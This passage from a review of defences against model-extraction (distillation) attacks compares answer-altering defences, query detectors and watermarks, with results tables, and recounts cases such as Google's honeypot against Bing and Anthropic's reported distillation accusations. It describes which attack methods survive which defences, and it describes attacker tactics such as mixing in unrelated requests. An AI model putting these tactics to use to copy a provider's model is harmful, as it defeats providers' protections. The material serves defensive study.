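A language model returns text, so its provider has more freedom than the owner of a hard-label classifier. The provider can reword an answer without making it wrong. Liu and colleagues tested three defences of this kind against the same set of attacks, with a 72-billion-parameter model as the target, a 7-billion-parameter model as the start of the clone, and 1,000 queries:

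- Antidistillation sampling steers the choice of words towards text that is less useful for training a clone.
- DOGe retrains the last layer of the model for the same purpose.
- Trace Rewriting passes each finished answer through a rewriting prompt.

SeqKD trains the clone directly on the target's answers, while SODA trains it to prefer those answers to its own. QEDKS generates its own questions, including follow-ups to earlier answers. The table gives the clone's average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

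| Defence | SeqKD | SODA | QEDKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 57.7% | 63.3% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 56.8% | 58.3% | 59.8% |
| DOGe | 56.6% | 57.5% | 63.8% |
| Trace Rewriting | 57.3% | 57.1% | 62.6% |

Only one of the nine combinations of attack and defense lowered the clone's accuracy by more than about one point. Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS clone's accuracy by 3.5 points and made its answers much less like the target's. QEDKS still produced the best clone of the three attacks. An attacker who picks the best method against each defense loses 3.5 points to antidistillation sampling, 0.8 to Trace Rewriting, and none to DOGe. Differences of under a point may only be variation between training runs.

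The test may limit how much a defence can achieve. In separate experiments with another pair of models and no defence, SeqKD clones were 60.7% accurate after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. Much of their measured ability therefore probably came from the starting model, and altering the answers can't remove that part. As with Shi and colleagues' clone, a defence may look weak because the clone gained little from the queries.

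Detectors succeeded in the opposite cases. MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS queries. Of the 20 SeqKD batches, which contained ordinary questions from a fixed collection, MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged one. A provider that combined a detector with altered answers could push attackers towards ordinary-looking questions, which gave weaker clones here. It is hard to judge from four batches how many honest customers the detector would flag.

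Liu and colleagues also tested watermarks, which are meant to carry a hidden signal from the altered text into the clone. For one of them, Radioactivity, a detector checks a suspect model for the signal and reports the probability of such a strong match arising by chance. That probability was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for the QEDKS clone trained on marked answers and 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the one trained on unmarked answers, so the tiny value was not evidence of the watermark. The ownership test for planted labels has the same weakness if the owner never tries it on models that can't carry the mark.

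These experiments show how much a defence hinders attackers, but none measures how much worse the altered text is for the people who asked for it.

### What is known of deployed services

Google provides the clearest public case of a large service giving deliberately wrong answers to expose copying. In 2011 it announced that it had made up about 100 search terms that nobody would normally type and planted an unrelated page as the top result for each. Its engineers searched for these terms at home using Internet Explorer with the Bing toolbar, and clicked on the planted results. Within weeks, Microsoft's search engine Bing was showing the same pages for some of the terms. Only seven to nine of the 100 carried over, but Bing was very unlikely to match a made-up term to the same unrelated page independently. Microsoft replied that clicks from customers who had agreed to share them were one of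 many signals that Bing used.

Honest users lost almost nothing when Google planted false results for nonsense searches, because they had no reason to make those searches. The trick worked because Google's own staff made the searches that Bing was observing. The owner of an image classifier can't control an attacker's queries in this way.

Pei and colleagues uploaded MNIST digits to Microsoft Azure's Custom Vision service, which trains a classifier on a customer's images, and then copied the classifier by querying it. With 20,000 queries they matched what an earlier attack achieved with 100,000. The experiment shows that copying works through a commercial service, but it doesn't show whether Azure altered any answers, and the copied model was trained on images the researchers had uploaded themselves.

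Recent statements from providers mostly concern language models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Both the figures and the attribution are the company's own. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic found that a single proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with unrelated customer requests.

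These figures are relevant to any detector that scores accounts. The D-ADD paper argues that opening thousands of accounts costs money, which is true, but some attackers evidently pay. At 16 true answers per account, the figure given earlier, 20,000 accounts would yield 320,000 labels, many times what a good CIFAR-10 clone needs. The attackers here also used a tactic that Jiang and colleagues considered against AMAO, mixing in other requests.

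Anthropic's response included detection systems, stricter checks on some types of account and, in wording reported by The Hacker News, "enhanced safeguards to reduce the efficacy of model outputs for illicit distillation". The company says that these should not make the service worse for legitimate customers, but it states this as an aim and gives no measurements. The safeguards could mean different wording, less visible reasoning or something else, so they are not evidence that Anthropic returns false answers.

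Honest customers may also train models on a provider's answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes authorised distillation as a common way to make small, cheap models. One usual method is to train the small model on a larger model's inputs and outputs. A customer doing this with permission sends many queries and needs accurate answers. A safeguard that made outputs worse for training would also harm that customer unless the provider could recognise and exempt the account.

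There is no public evidence that any provider returns false labels from a classifier to hinder copying, though some may do so. A provider would have good reason to keep such a defence quiet, since attackers could adapt to it and customers would object. Outsiders would also struggle to notice it, because a 95% accurate service already makes about 500 mistakes in 10,000 answers, and planted errors at the 0.109% rate of the CIFAR-10 watermark would add about ten more.
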